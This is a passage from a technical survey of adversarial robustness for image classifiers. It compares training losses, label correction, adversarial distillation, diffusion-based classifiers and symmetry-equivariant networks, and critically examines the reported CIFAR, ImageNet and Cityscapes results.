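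The baseline also matters. Pang and colleagues compare their models with versions trained without CutMix, a technique that pastes part of one training image into another. They left it out because its benefit seemed to depend on how the software divides the work between processors. Wang and colleagues, a team that includes Pang, later listed higher figures for the same defence, presumably from versions with CutMix. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ unless otherwise noted.

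| Dataset and network | Squared error, β = 3 | Squared error, β = 4 | Baseline without CutMix | Baseline as listed by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 88.61 / 61.04 | 88.10 / 61.51 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 87.33 / 60.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.01 / 63.35 | 88.57 / 63.74 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 88.54 / 64.20 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 91.52 / 77.89 | 90.83 / 78.10 | 90.24 / 77.37 | 91.79 / 78.69 |
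| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.66 / 31.08 | 62.08 / 31.40 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 62.41 / 32.06 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.56 / 33.05 | 63.99 / 33.65 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 63.56 / 34.64 |

Squared error at β = 4 beats the baseline without CutMix on both measures in every row. It clearly beats the higher figures on both measures only in the first row, where the 61.51% is above the average of 61.11% in the experiment that varied β. But the baselines trained for twice as many passes through the data and with batches twice as large, so squared error might have closed some of the gap with equal training.

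Better training images improved accuracy more than changing the loss did. Wang and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 with the same batch size and the same number of generated images and passes, but took the images from a newer diffusion model and kept only the best fifth. They describe their method as TRADES with β = 5. It reached 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, about 3 and 2 points above squared error with the older images. With 50 million images and the larger network, they reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

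### Later comparisons of the losses

Liu comes closest to an independent replication, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In ordinary adversarial training, squared error raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.88% to 48.43% and the final AutoAttack accuracy from 41.07% to 44.73%, so it reduced robust overfitting but did not remove it. With a learning rate that rises and then falls smoothly, the final model trained with squared error had 84.21% clean and 48.04% robust accuracy, compared with 82.52% and 45.19% for cross-entropy.

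The difference was smaller for TRADES, where the final models had 80.84% clean and 50.14% robust accuracy with squared error, and 80.63% and 49.54% with KL divergence. Liu presents this as a comparison under one training protocol, but the paper's summary of the settings lists different learning-rate schedules for the two methods. Liu also says that both methods still sacrifice some clean accuracy for robustness.

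An explanation based on SCORE does not easily fit Liu's preferred loss. The loss compares the network's raw scores, before they are turned into probabilities, with a rescaled one-hot vector. It is therefore not a distance between label distributions, and the theorems do not cover it. With the smooth learning-rate schedule, it reached 84.89% clean and 48.59% robust accuracy, slightly better than ordinary squared error.

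In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023) prove that KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy. The squared error is on the differences between the network's raw scores. In TRADES, it adjusts the prediction on the clean image, while the cross-entropy adjusts the prediction on the attacked image. The weights are products of the clean probabilities, so the squared error has little effect when the model is confident about the clean image. With two labels, the weight is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99.

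Cui and colleagues then let the squared error adjust the attacked prediction as well and based the error's weights on class averages. They report state-of-the-art robustness on RobustBench. Their loss still penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, so changing the form of the loss can improve robustness without changing how robustness is defined.

*D2R* (2025) combines KL divergence with squared error. *PIAT* (2023) argues that demanding identical predictions on clean and attacked images is too strict, an objection close to that of Pang and colleagues. It recommends matching the relative sizes of the raw scores instead. PIAT loosens the requirement by the same rule for every image, whereas SCORE would allow a prediction to change only as far as the true label distribution does.

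## Estimating the label distribution at perturbed inputs

Training that minimises an upper bound on SCORE still uses the stored label as the target everywhere in B(x). To train for equivariance directly, researchers need an estimate of $p_d(y|x')$, the true label distribution at the perturbed image. They have tried to get one from models of the image distribution and from other classifiers. The estimate has to be accurate at the points an attack selects, which is where classifiers make the most mistakes.

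### Subtracting two scores

Pang and colleagues first tried to estimate the gradient of the true label distribution, which a direct attack on SCORE requires. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

$$\nabla_x \log p_d(y|x) = s_y(x) - s(x)$$

The first part, $s_y(x)$, is the score for label y, the gradient of $\log p_d(x|y)$. The second, $s(x)$, is the score for images in general, the gradient of $\log p_d(x)$. A network can learn both by denoising score matching, in which it is trained to predict the direction from an image with added Gaussian noise back to the original. Many originals could have produced the same noisy image, so the network learns the average direction, which is proportional to the score of the noisy images.

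The scores that Pang and colleagues obtained this way were good enough to generate high-quality images, but their variance was too high for training a classifier. The subtraction is a likely reason. In the earlier example, a measurement is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.6, the score for dogs is 40 and the general score is only about 0.0045 lower, so a 1% error in either score is about 0.4, almost 90 times the difference between them.

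Exact scores would not be enough either, because they give the slope of the label distribution and not its value. Even after adding up the slopes along the path from x to x', one would need to know the distribution at x. Pang and colleagues took the approach no further, although they call score-based learning a promising way to optimise SCORE.

### Label noise from copied labels

Adversarial training gives a perturbed input x' the label of the original input x. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that this puts wrong labels into the training set. Suppose an attack moves images from a, where the true probability of "cat" is 0.9, to b, where it is 0.6. About 90% of the moved images carry the label "cat", but only 60% should. At least 30% of the labels are wrong, even if every label was right before the attack.

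The 30% is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half their $\ell_1$ distance. Dong and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels, $p_e$, is at least the average of this distance, minus a small allowance for sampling. They then bound the distance itself, for an attack that follows the gradient of the true distribution. With probability 1 − δ,

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

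Here q is the average true probability of the stored label, N is the number of images, L is an upper limit on the slope of the true probability, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are that probability's smallest and largest curvatures within the budget. For small budgets, the bound implies more label noise when the budget is larger or the images are more ambiguous.

The bound requires $\sigma_m$ to be positive, so the probability of the stored label must curve upwards in every direction. A logistic curve curves upwards only where the probability is below one half, so the condition probably fails for most clearly labelled images. But the basic argument does not need this condition. If the true distribution changes between x and x', a copied label comes from the wrong distribution.

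Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain robust overfitting, the drop in robust test accuracy late in training. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then used standard training to fit a new network to these fixed images. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit when trained on unaltered images or on images with Gaussian noise of up to 80/255. In adversarial training, overfitting also depended on the budget and on how confidently other networks classified the training images, as the theory predicts.

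These results show that the attack's direction matters, but they don't show that the true labels changed. The attack may instead have added patterns that people ignore but networks associate with other labels, which would mislead training in the same way. Still, the account in which networks memorise wrong labels fits the earlier evidence better than the explanation based on the constant C. More images should help a network that memorises wrong labels, and extra generated images do eliminate robust overfitting.

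### Labels from an earlier model

To correct the labels, Dong and colleagues first train a model adversarially in the usual way and then freeze it. A second model trains on attacked images, with labels that mix the frozen model's prediction $f(x')$ and the copied label y:

$$\lambda f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)y$$

The temperature T divides the frozen model's raw scores, so a T above 1 makes its prediction less confident. Because the frozen model labels x' rather than x, the target can vary within B(x), as SCORE requires. For a ResNet-18, the table shows AutoAttack accuracy at the best point in training and at the end of training, and clean accuracy at the best point.

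| Dataset | Labels | Best AutoAttack | Final AutoAttack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Copied | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% |
| | Mixed, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 82.89% |
| | Mixed, T = 1.47, λ = 0.8 | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Copied | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.33% |
| | Mixed, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 25.77% | 23.58% | 57.24% |
| | Mixed, T = 1.53, λ = 0.83 | 26.36% | 26.24% | 58.80% |

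The best settings almost eliminate overfitting and raise both accuracies by more than a percentage point. Dong and colleagues choose these settings automatically by maximising the probability that the mixed prediction assigns to the correct labels of attacked validation images. But the dataset has labels only for the original images, and if those are used as the correct labels, the method tunes its correction towards the same labels it is supposed to correct.

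The theory gives little reason to trust the frozen model at x'. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained model comes close to the true distribution near most training images, but their error bound includes a term of at least Lε. The true distribution can change by at most Lε between x and x', so a model that returned the correct distribution for x when given x' would also satisfy the guarantee. Dong and colleagues also prove that some temperature makes the prediction at least as accurate as before, but this is trivial because T = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged.

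### Teachers that label the perturbed image

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger teacher network. Adversarial distillation is meant to transfer robustness as well. An early method, *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), uses the teacher's prediction on the clean image as the target for every perturbed version of that image. This target is softer than a stored label, but it still enforces invariance.

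Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, let the teacher label the perturbed image instead. Their method, AdaAD, uses projected gradient descent to search for the point where student S and teacher T disagree most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,T(x')\right)$$

It then adjusts the student to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(S(x^*)\,\|\,T(x^*))$. The resulting error closely resembles SCORE:

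$$R_{\text{AdaAD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,T(x')\right)\right]$$

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(\cdot|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\right)\right]$$

The teacher replaces the true distribution. The order of the arguments also differs, which changes the size of the error but not the solution, since either error is zero only when the two distributions match. Unlike the true distribution, the teacher has a gradient that can be computed, so the search that is impossible under SCORE becomes routine.

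Huang and colleagues call the teacher a "well-estimated probability generator" throughout B(x). If a distance replaces KL divergence, the student's SCORE is at most its AdaAD error plus the teacher's SCORE, by the triangle inequality. Training can reduce only the AdaAD error, so a small bound depends on the assumption that the teacher is accurate, and nobody can measure the teacher's SCORE on photographs.

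The teachers came from adversarial training, which pushes models towards invariance. In the two-input example, a teacher trained perfectly for invariance predicts 0.75 at both a and b. A student that copies it has an AdaAD error of zero but a SCORE of 0.072, the same as if it had been trained for invariance directly. Huang and colleagues point out that real teachers' predictions vary within B(x), but this does not show that they vary in the same way as the true label distribution.

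The table gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. The two teachers are wide networks, WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-34-20.

| Target at x' | WideResNet-34-10 teacher | WideResNet-34-20 teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Stored label, no teacher | 82.95 / 47.69 | 82.95 / 47.69 |
| Teacher's prediction at x | 83.60 / 48.45 | 83.52 / 48.66 |
| Teacher's prediction at x' (AdaAD) | 86.75 / 50.06 | 85.58 / 51.37 |
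| The teacher itself | 87.20 / 51.79 | 86.03 / 57.71 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the target label distribution as the image is perturbed improves both clean and AutoAttack accuracy by about two to three points. The gains fall to 1.21 points of clean accuracy and 0.55 points of AutoAttack accuracy when the teacher has the same architecture as the student. On CIFAR-100, the change raises clean accuracy from 59.55% to 62.19% but lowers AutoAttack accuracy from 27.77% to 26.74%.

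Some of the benefit comes from the search. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) found that AdaAD's robustness on CIFAR-100 dropped significantly when the search attacked the student alone. Its own method instead matches the student's input gradients to the teacher's. This closely resembles the gradient penalty in the expansion of SCORE, with the teacher's gradient in place of the true one. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) keeps the teacher in the search but assumes that the teacher's raw scores change linearly around x. This makes the search nearly four times as fast as AdaAD's, with comparable robustness.

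The clearest sign of equivariance comes from larger perturbation sets. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, the clean accuracy of methods with fixed targets fell below 60%. AdaAD's clean accuracy hardly changed, and with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rose from 50.06% to 52.86%. A fixed label becomes less plausible as the image changes, but a teacher's prediction can change too. The result therefore fits Pang and colleagues' claim that SCORE allows any perturbation set. But the student is now more robust than its teacher, so some of the improvement must come from where the two differ.

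### When the teacher is wrong

The WideResNet-34-10 teacher has an AutoAttack accuracy of 51.79%, so for almost half of the test images it gives a wrong label somewhere in B(x). AdaAD's search may lead to such points because it maximizes the disagreement between student and teacher, regardless of which is wrong. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 everywhere in B(x). At one point, the student gives 0.6 and the teacher 0.9, a divergence of 0.31. At another, the student correctly gives 0.9 and the teacher 0.2, a divergence of 1.15. The search favors the second point, where the update moves the student's correct prediction toward the teacher's wrong one.

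*Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) found a related problem in methods with a fixed target, where the teacher became less accurate on images perturbed to fool the student as training went on. The paper's remedy is to rely only partly on the teacher's predictions and increasingly on the student's own. When Huang and colleagues added this remedy to AdaAD, the AutoAttack accuracy of ResNet-18 rose from 51.37% to 52.96% with the stronger teacher, but that of the smaller MobileNetV2 fell from 47.97% to 46.03% with the weaker teacher. The student's predictions are not independent evidence about the true label, so the remedy can replace the teacher's errors with the student's.

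A more robust teacher does not always help. *MMARD* (2025) reports that students trained with other methods did worse when their teachers were larger and performed better. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies distillation in a mathematical model where the attack weakens the signal for the correct label. If the attack budget is smaller than the signal, the correct label never changes, so this model cannot show whether a teacher follows real changes in the correct label.

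### Softer labels that stay fixed

Teachers supply soft labels as well as moving ones, and soft labels may account for much of the improvement. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, provide a useful comparison. Their method, ADR, needs no separate teacher. It keeps a running average of the model's own weights during training and uses the averaged model's prediction $P_t(x)$ to soften the stored label:

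$$P(x) = \lambda_x P_t(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,y$$

If the stored label is "cat", $\lambda_x$ is 0.8 and the averaged model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the new label gives "cat" 0.76. When the averaged model gives another label a higher probability than the stored one, the method reduces $\lambda_x$ by the difference between the two probabilities. For a prediction of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", $\lambda_x$ falls to 0.6 and "cat" receives 0.64. The stored label therefore always stays the most probable. As training proceeds, the method relies more on the averaged model and lowers the temperature of that model's predictions.

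Wu and colleagues compute this label at the clean image and use it for every point in B(x). They argue that all points near an image should share one smooth target, partly because they found that the predictions of robust models change little under attack. Under SCORE, the true distribution would also have to change equally little. In the two-input example, perfect labels of this kind would be 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b, and training on them would still lead to 0.75 at both.

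Even so, ADR raised a ResNet-18's best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.81% to 50.38% and its final AutoAttack accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18%. The best model's clean accuracy stayed about the same. The 1.57-point gain in best AutoAttack accuracy is close to the 1.70 points that Dong and colleagues obtained with labels computed at x'. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the similarity suggests that most of the gain comes from softening the label rather than from computing it at x'. ADR adds about two seconds to an 81-second pass through the data.

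### Bayes' rule with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. A model trained with labels can also estimate how probable an image is for each label. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turn these estimates into a classifier. If all labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y|x') = \frac{p(x'|y)}{\sum_k p(x'|k)}$$

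To estimate $p(x'|y)$, the program adds random noise to the image and asks the diffusion model to predict that noise, given label y. The weighted average squared error, $\ell_y$, is low when the image suits the label. Apart from a small constant, $-\ell_y$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x'|y)$, so the classifier uses

$$p(y|x') \approx \frac{e^{-\ell_y}}{\sum_k e^{-\ell_k}}$$

This formula gives the value of the label distribution at x', which the score-based approach did not. It is exact if the gap between the bound and the true log-probability is the same for every label, because an equal gap cancels. However, even small differences in the gap between labels matter. For the 60/40 cat image, $\ell$ should be only 0.41 lower for "cat" than for "dog". If the gap were larger by 2 for "cat", the classifier would give "cat" a probability of 17% instead of 60%.

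Chen and colleagues expect diffusion models to be more reliable than ordinary classifiers away from natural images, because diffusion models are also trained on noisy images. Their theoretical argument supports a weaker claim. They analyse a diffusion model that is optimal on a set of examples including the test images, and show that it favours the label whose examples lie closest to the input. This ideal classifier is robust because its examples include the original image and its label, and the original is usually the closest example to a slightly perturbed copy. Its robustness is therefore little evidence about whether it follows the true distribution between images.

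Real diffusion models estimate probabilities imperfectly, so in the practical version Chen and colleagues first adjust the perturbed image to make it more probable, and then classify the result. This gives a label distribution for the adjusted image, while SCORE requires the one at x'.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Chen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 75.67% for their diffusion classifier, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model they compare it with. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey has since nearly matched this, at 75.28%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the diffusion classifier optimises each input before labelling it, and RobustBench excludes such designs. Chen and colleagues designed attacks for their classifier and found that its gradients varied little, which makes hidden weaknesses less likely. They exposed such a weakness in DiffPure, an older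 defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images before an ordinary classifier labels them. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53% when they attacked it with exact gradients.

The classifier also requires a lot of computation. With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, the basic method would run the network 10,000 times to classify one image, even with a single noise sample per level. Chen and colleagues modify the network to predict the noise for all labels at once, which cuts this to 1,000 runs, and they reduce the computation further by sampling more efficiently. Training with SCORE on targets from this classifier would require repeating this calculation, and computing its gradient, at every step of every attack.

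## Equivariance under rotations and other known transformations

Training under SCORE needs an estimate of how the true label distribution responds to small changes to an image, because for most of them nobody knows. For some changes the response is known in advance, as when a molecule rotates and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. The older and more common sense of "equivariance" is group equivariance. A model has it if its output follows such a known rule when the input is transformed in a known way.

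### Labels that stay and forces that turn

A group is a set of transformations that people can undo and combine without leaving the set. Rotations form a group, because every rotation has a reverse and two rotations in a row make another rotation. A model f is equivariant under a group if, for every input x and every transformation g in the group,

$$f(g \cdot x) = \rho(g)\,f(x)$$

where ρ(g) is the change that g should cause in the output. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing.

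A handwritten 4 turned by 20 degrees is still a 4, so a digit classifier's output should stay the same. A predicted force, however, should rotate with the atoms. Suppose a model predicts a force of (1, 0) on an atom, pointing right. If all the atoms are rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, the model should predict (0, 1), pointing up. A model that still predicted (1, 0) would be invariant to the rotation, and its prediction would be wrong.

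Even for digits, labels are invariant only under small enough rotations. Any group of rotations that contains a 20-degree turn also contains the 180-degree turn made by repeating it nine times, which changes a 6 into a 9.

Local equivariance has no fixed rule ρ(g), but it is related to equivariance under a group. If rotation leaves the true label distribution unchanged, a model that matches this distribution everywhere is rotation-invariant. A rotation-invariant model need not match the distribution, though, since a classifier that always outputs "cat" is invariant under every group.

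### Robustness for tasks with a known symmetry

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, asked what robustness should mean when the task has a symmetry. Robustness usually requires that changing the input by at most ε, measured by a distance $d_{\text{in}}$, changes the model's prediction by at most δ, measured by a distance $d_{\text{out}}$. They argue that both distances are unsuitable for such tasks.

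Consider a point cloud, which describes an object as a list of coordinates. If the list contains the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), swapping them moves each entry by 5. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is then about 7.1, although the object is the same. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore measure the distance after the best possible alignment:

$$\hat d_{\text{in}}(x,x') = \min_{g} d_{\text{in}}(x,\, g\cdot x')$$

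In the example, this distance is zero. They require the new distance to be the same for all transformed versions of x', never to exceed the original distance, and otherwise to be as large as possible. Only this formula meets all three conditions. If a candidate γ meets the first two, then $\gamma(x,x') = \gamma(x, g\cdot x') \le d_{\text{in}}(x, g\cdot x')$ for every g, so γ cannot exceed the minimum over g, and that minimum also meets the first two conditions.

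For outputs, comparing f(x) directly with f(g·x') would penalise correct predictions, since a force of length 1 changes by about 1.41 in a quarter turn. Looking for the best alignment of the outputs would be too lenient, because it would excuse a model that turned the forces by the wrong angle. Schuchardt and colleagues instead undo exactly the transformation that the input underwent. A prediction f(x) is robust if

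$$\max_{g}\;\max_{x':\, d_{\text{in}}(x,x')\le\epsilon} d_{\text{out}}\left(f(x),\; g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')\right) \le \delta$$

If the group contains only the transformation that does nothing, this is the usual requirement. If ε is zero, it measures only how far the model departs from equivariance.

The definition resembles SCORE for the transformations in the group, because the target moves with the correct answer. For the remaining small perturbation, it requires the prediction to stay close to f(x). A small movement of one atom changes the true forces, so an accurate model violates the definition unless δ is large enough to allow for that change. The definition also compares the model's predictions only with each other, so a model that predicts zero force everywhere satisfies it with δ = 0.

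### Why ordinary certificates carry over

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction by more than δ. For an equivariant model, $g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')$ equals $f(x')$, so the definition reduces to the usual requirement. An ordinary certificate therefore also covers every transformed version of the perturbed inputs.

Suppose a certificate shows that a graph classification network withstands the addition or removal of any two connections. If the network ignores how the nodes are numbered, the certificate still holds when an attacker also renumbers them. The aligned distance here is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of connections one must change to make two graphs the same apart from numbering. Deciding whether this distance is below a given value is NP-hard, but the certificate does not require computing it.

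Randomized smoothing can certify almost any network, but combining the predictions on noisy inputs can destroy the symmetry. For example, taking the median of each force component separately gives a result that depends on the direction of the axes. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that smoothing preserves the symmetry if both the noise and the combining rule are equivariant. For forces, they add Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions and predict the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

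On MD17, a collection of molecular configurations, their smoothed model predicted forces with average errors of 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, they proved average limits on the change in the predicted forces that were 2 to 13 times smaller than those errors. Two femtometres is 1/50,000 of an ångström, and neighbouring atoms are typically one or two ångströms apart. The proof therefore covers only tiny changes of shape, although it covers rotations of any size because of the model's architecture.

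They also certified two networks on ModelNet40, a set of point clouds from 40 classes of objects. Both networks were more than 80% accurate, but one had much higher provable robustness. Matching the symmetry of the task therefore does not determine how robust a network is to other perturbations.

The approach requires knowing the task's symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues add that some models without built-in symmetry, such as vision transformers, perform better, and that image interpolation can break a symmetry that holds in theory.

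### Attacks that rotate or shift the image

Building a symmetry into a network should help most against attacks that use the same transformation. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable than regular ones to geometric attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

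*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tested an image classifier designed to ignore cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Adding positional encoding, which supplies information about where each part of the image lies, breaks this invariance. Networks that kept the encoding at test time were much more vulnerable to adversarial cyclic shifts. Removing the encoding after training restored the consistency of the strictly invariant design.

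Training can also encourage a known symmetry. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes adapting the training, rather than the network's structure, to a model of how inputs vary. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) claims in its title that penalizing predictions that change under transformations such as rotations and shifts is enough to improve both accuracy and robustness to those transformations.

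The true label distribution should stay constant under small rotations and shifts. Wherever it does, the standard robust error and SCORE agree, so local equivariance gives no reason to expect a conflict here.

### Symmetry against small pixel changes

It is less clear why rotation equivariance should protect a network from altered colour values, but Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that it does, even without adversarial training. They built networks of 4 or 10 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In their parallel design, the first layer has an ordinary branch and a branch equivariant to rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and one version adds a branch for changes of scale. Their cascaded design applies the operations one after another. They also tested networks in which every convolutional layer is rotation-equivariant.

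On CIFAR-100, under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, the baseline network was 2.49% accurate. Adding a rotation branch raised accuracy to 24.72%, and adding a second branch as well raised it to 29.62%. At a budget of 0.04, the accuracy of the network with both branches fell to 6.04%. The table compares the fully equivariant 10-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network after adversarial training. A budget of 0.03 is just below the standard budget of 8/255.

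| Budget | Equivariant, ordinary training: FGSM | Equivariant, ordinary training: PGD | Ordinary network, adversarial training: FGSM | Ordinary network, adversarial training: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 67.09% | 52.37% | 66.1% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 60.23% | 37.80% | 57.3% | 42.1% |

These would be remarkable results, since an ordinarily trained network usually has almost no robust accuracy at this budget. But Wang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, and they do not report the number of PGD steps or the step size. Weak attacks and gradient masking have produced similar figures before.

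Their results on corrupted images are another reason for doubt. They attacked CIFAR-10C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. At a budget of 0.01, average accuracy was 7.28% for the baseline and 13.59% for the parallel network with a rotation branch, but only 2.95% for the network with both branches. This last network's accuracy was 8.38% even when the only corruption was a change in brightness. If symmetry had made its predictions smooth, a change in brightness should not have removed nearly all of the protection.

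### Theorems with "much greater than" signs

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Their Theorem 1 states that the gradient of an equivariant network has the same norm at an image x and at its rotated copies. This is true for quarter turns, which only rearrange pixels, but it does not make the gradient small. A classifier whose score is sin(1000r), where r is the input's distance from the origin, is invariant under every rotation, yet its label flips whenever r changes by about 0.003. The proof then equates the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of x with the gradient at x, although the neighbourhood contains inputs that are not rotated copies of x.

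Theorem 2 splits a perturbation into a part along the orbit, the set of transformed copies of x, and a part $\delta_\perp$ perpendicular to it. It states that

$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta_\perp)-\nabla f(x)\|_2 \gg \|\nabla f(x+\delta_G)-\nabla f(x)\|_2$$

where $\delta_G$ is the part along the orbit. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but the theorem gives no factor, so nobody can check the claim or derive a robustness guarantee from it. The proof shows only that symmetry does not restrict the left-hand side, which therefore may be large. It need not be. The sum of all pixel values is rotation-invariant and has the same gradient everywhere, so both sides are zero.

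The theorem also does not fit the networks, which use only four rotations. The orbit then has at most four separate images, so no small perturbation runs along it and $\delta_G$ is always zero. Even if the inequality did hold, it would mean that gradients are unsteady in exactly the directions that pixel attacks use, which would not be an argument for robustness.

*Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023) compared equivariant with invariant image representations on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. The equivariant model was more accurate on every type of corruption, with a mean corruption error of 0.81, compared with 0.845 for the invariant model. These corruptions are not designed to fool the network, so the result is only weak evidence about robustness to attacks.

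### The trade-off between spatial and adversarial robustness

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, reached a conclusion that is in tension with that of Wang and colleagues. They start by observing that a perfectly rotation-invariant classifier is exactly as vulnerable on rotated images as on upright ones. If a perturbation fools the classifier on an image, the rotated perturbation fools it on the rotated image, and rotating a perturbation does not change its $\ell_\infty$ size.

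Real networks are only approximately invariant. Kamath and colleagues found that training networks with larger random rotations made them more invariant but less robust to PGD, whether the networks were standard or rotation-equivariant. They also found that adversarial training with larger budgets reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same when the image was rotated. The table shows results for VGG16, a standard network, on CIFAR-10. The PGD budget is 8/255, and the last column gives accuracy on images rotated by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

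| Training | PGD | Clean accuracy | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05% | 92.89% | 33.99% |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 0.00% | 85.00% | 83.78% |
| Adversarial | 44.88% | 80.08% | 33.07% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 32.79% | 54.60% | 53.69% |
| Adversarial, then rotations only | 0.00% | 85.46% | 83.99% |
| Rotations, then gradually harder adversarial training with rotations | 37.16% | 66.58% | 63.04% |

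Adding rotations to adversarial training lowers accuracy under PGD by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25 points. Adversarial training alone barely lowers accuracy on rotated images, which was already poor. The method in the last row increases the range of rotations and the perturbation budget in stages. It beats ordinary adversarial training with rotations on all three measures, so at least part of the trade-off comes from the training procedure.

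Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial task. One coordinate matches the label, +1 or −1, with probability p. Each of d other coordinates is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by $2/\sqrt d$ in a direction that depends on the label. A cyclic reordering of these coordinates represents a rotation. If p is 0.6, a classifier that is right on 97% of reordered inputs can be right on at most 35% of attacked ones.

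The proof depends on judging attacked inputs by their original labels. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the attacker may change each coordinate by $4/\sqrt d$, which is just enough to reverse every shift. A typical input with label +1 then looks like a typical input with label −1. At p = 0.6, the true probability of its original label falls from over 99.9% to under 0.1%. Under SCORE, a classifier that changes its answer is correct, so the theorem does not establish a trade-off for that definition. This problem affects the experiments less, because most CIFAR-10 images keep their hard label under perturbations of 8/255.

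### Restoring equivariance at test time

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, try to avoid the trade-off by leaving training unchanged and repairing each image before the network makes its final prediction. Much of their work concerns segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as road or car. Flipping a street scene should flip the map of labels too. They found that attacks often break this consistency. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the average similarity between a network's features and the realigned features of transformed copies fell from 0.694 to 0.448 under attack. On ImageNet, the similarity hardly changed, from 0.539 to 0.538.

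The repair searches for a small change r to the received image that makes the network's features as consistent as possible across eight transformations: four changes of size, a flip, two small rotations and a change of colour. It takes 20 gradient steps and needs no labels. Every position in the feature map must agree with its counterpart, so a map of 100 by 100 positions gives 10,000 constraints.

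An attacker who knows about the repair can plan for it. The BPDA attack, for example, runs the repair when computing predictions but treats it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. The table compares this repair with a similar one that requires invariant features, at an attack budget of 4/255. ImageNet scores are accuracies, and Cityscapes scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 for a perfect match.

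| Network | Images | No repair | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | Clean | 51.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| | PGD | 26.5 | 28.6 | 32.2 |
| | BPDA | 26.5 | 28.9 | 30.4 |
| Cityscapes, adversarially trained | Clean | 53.23 | 49.04 | 48.74 |
| | PGD | 26.61 | 27.74 | 29.65 |
| | BPDA | 26.61 | 23.31 | 29.83 |
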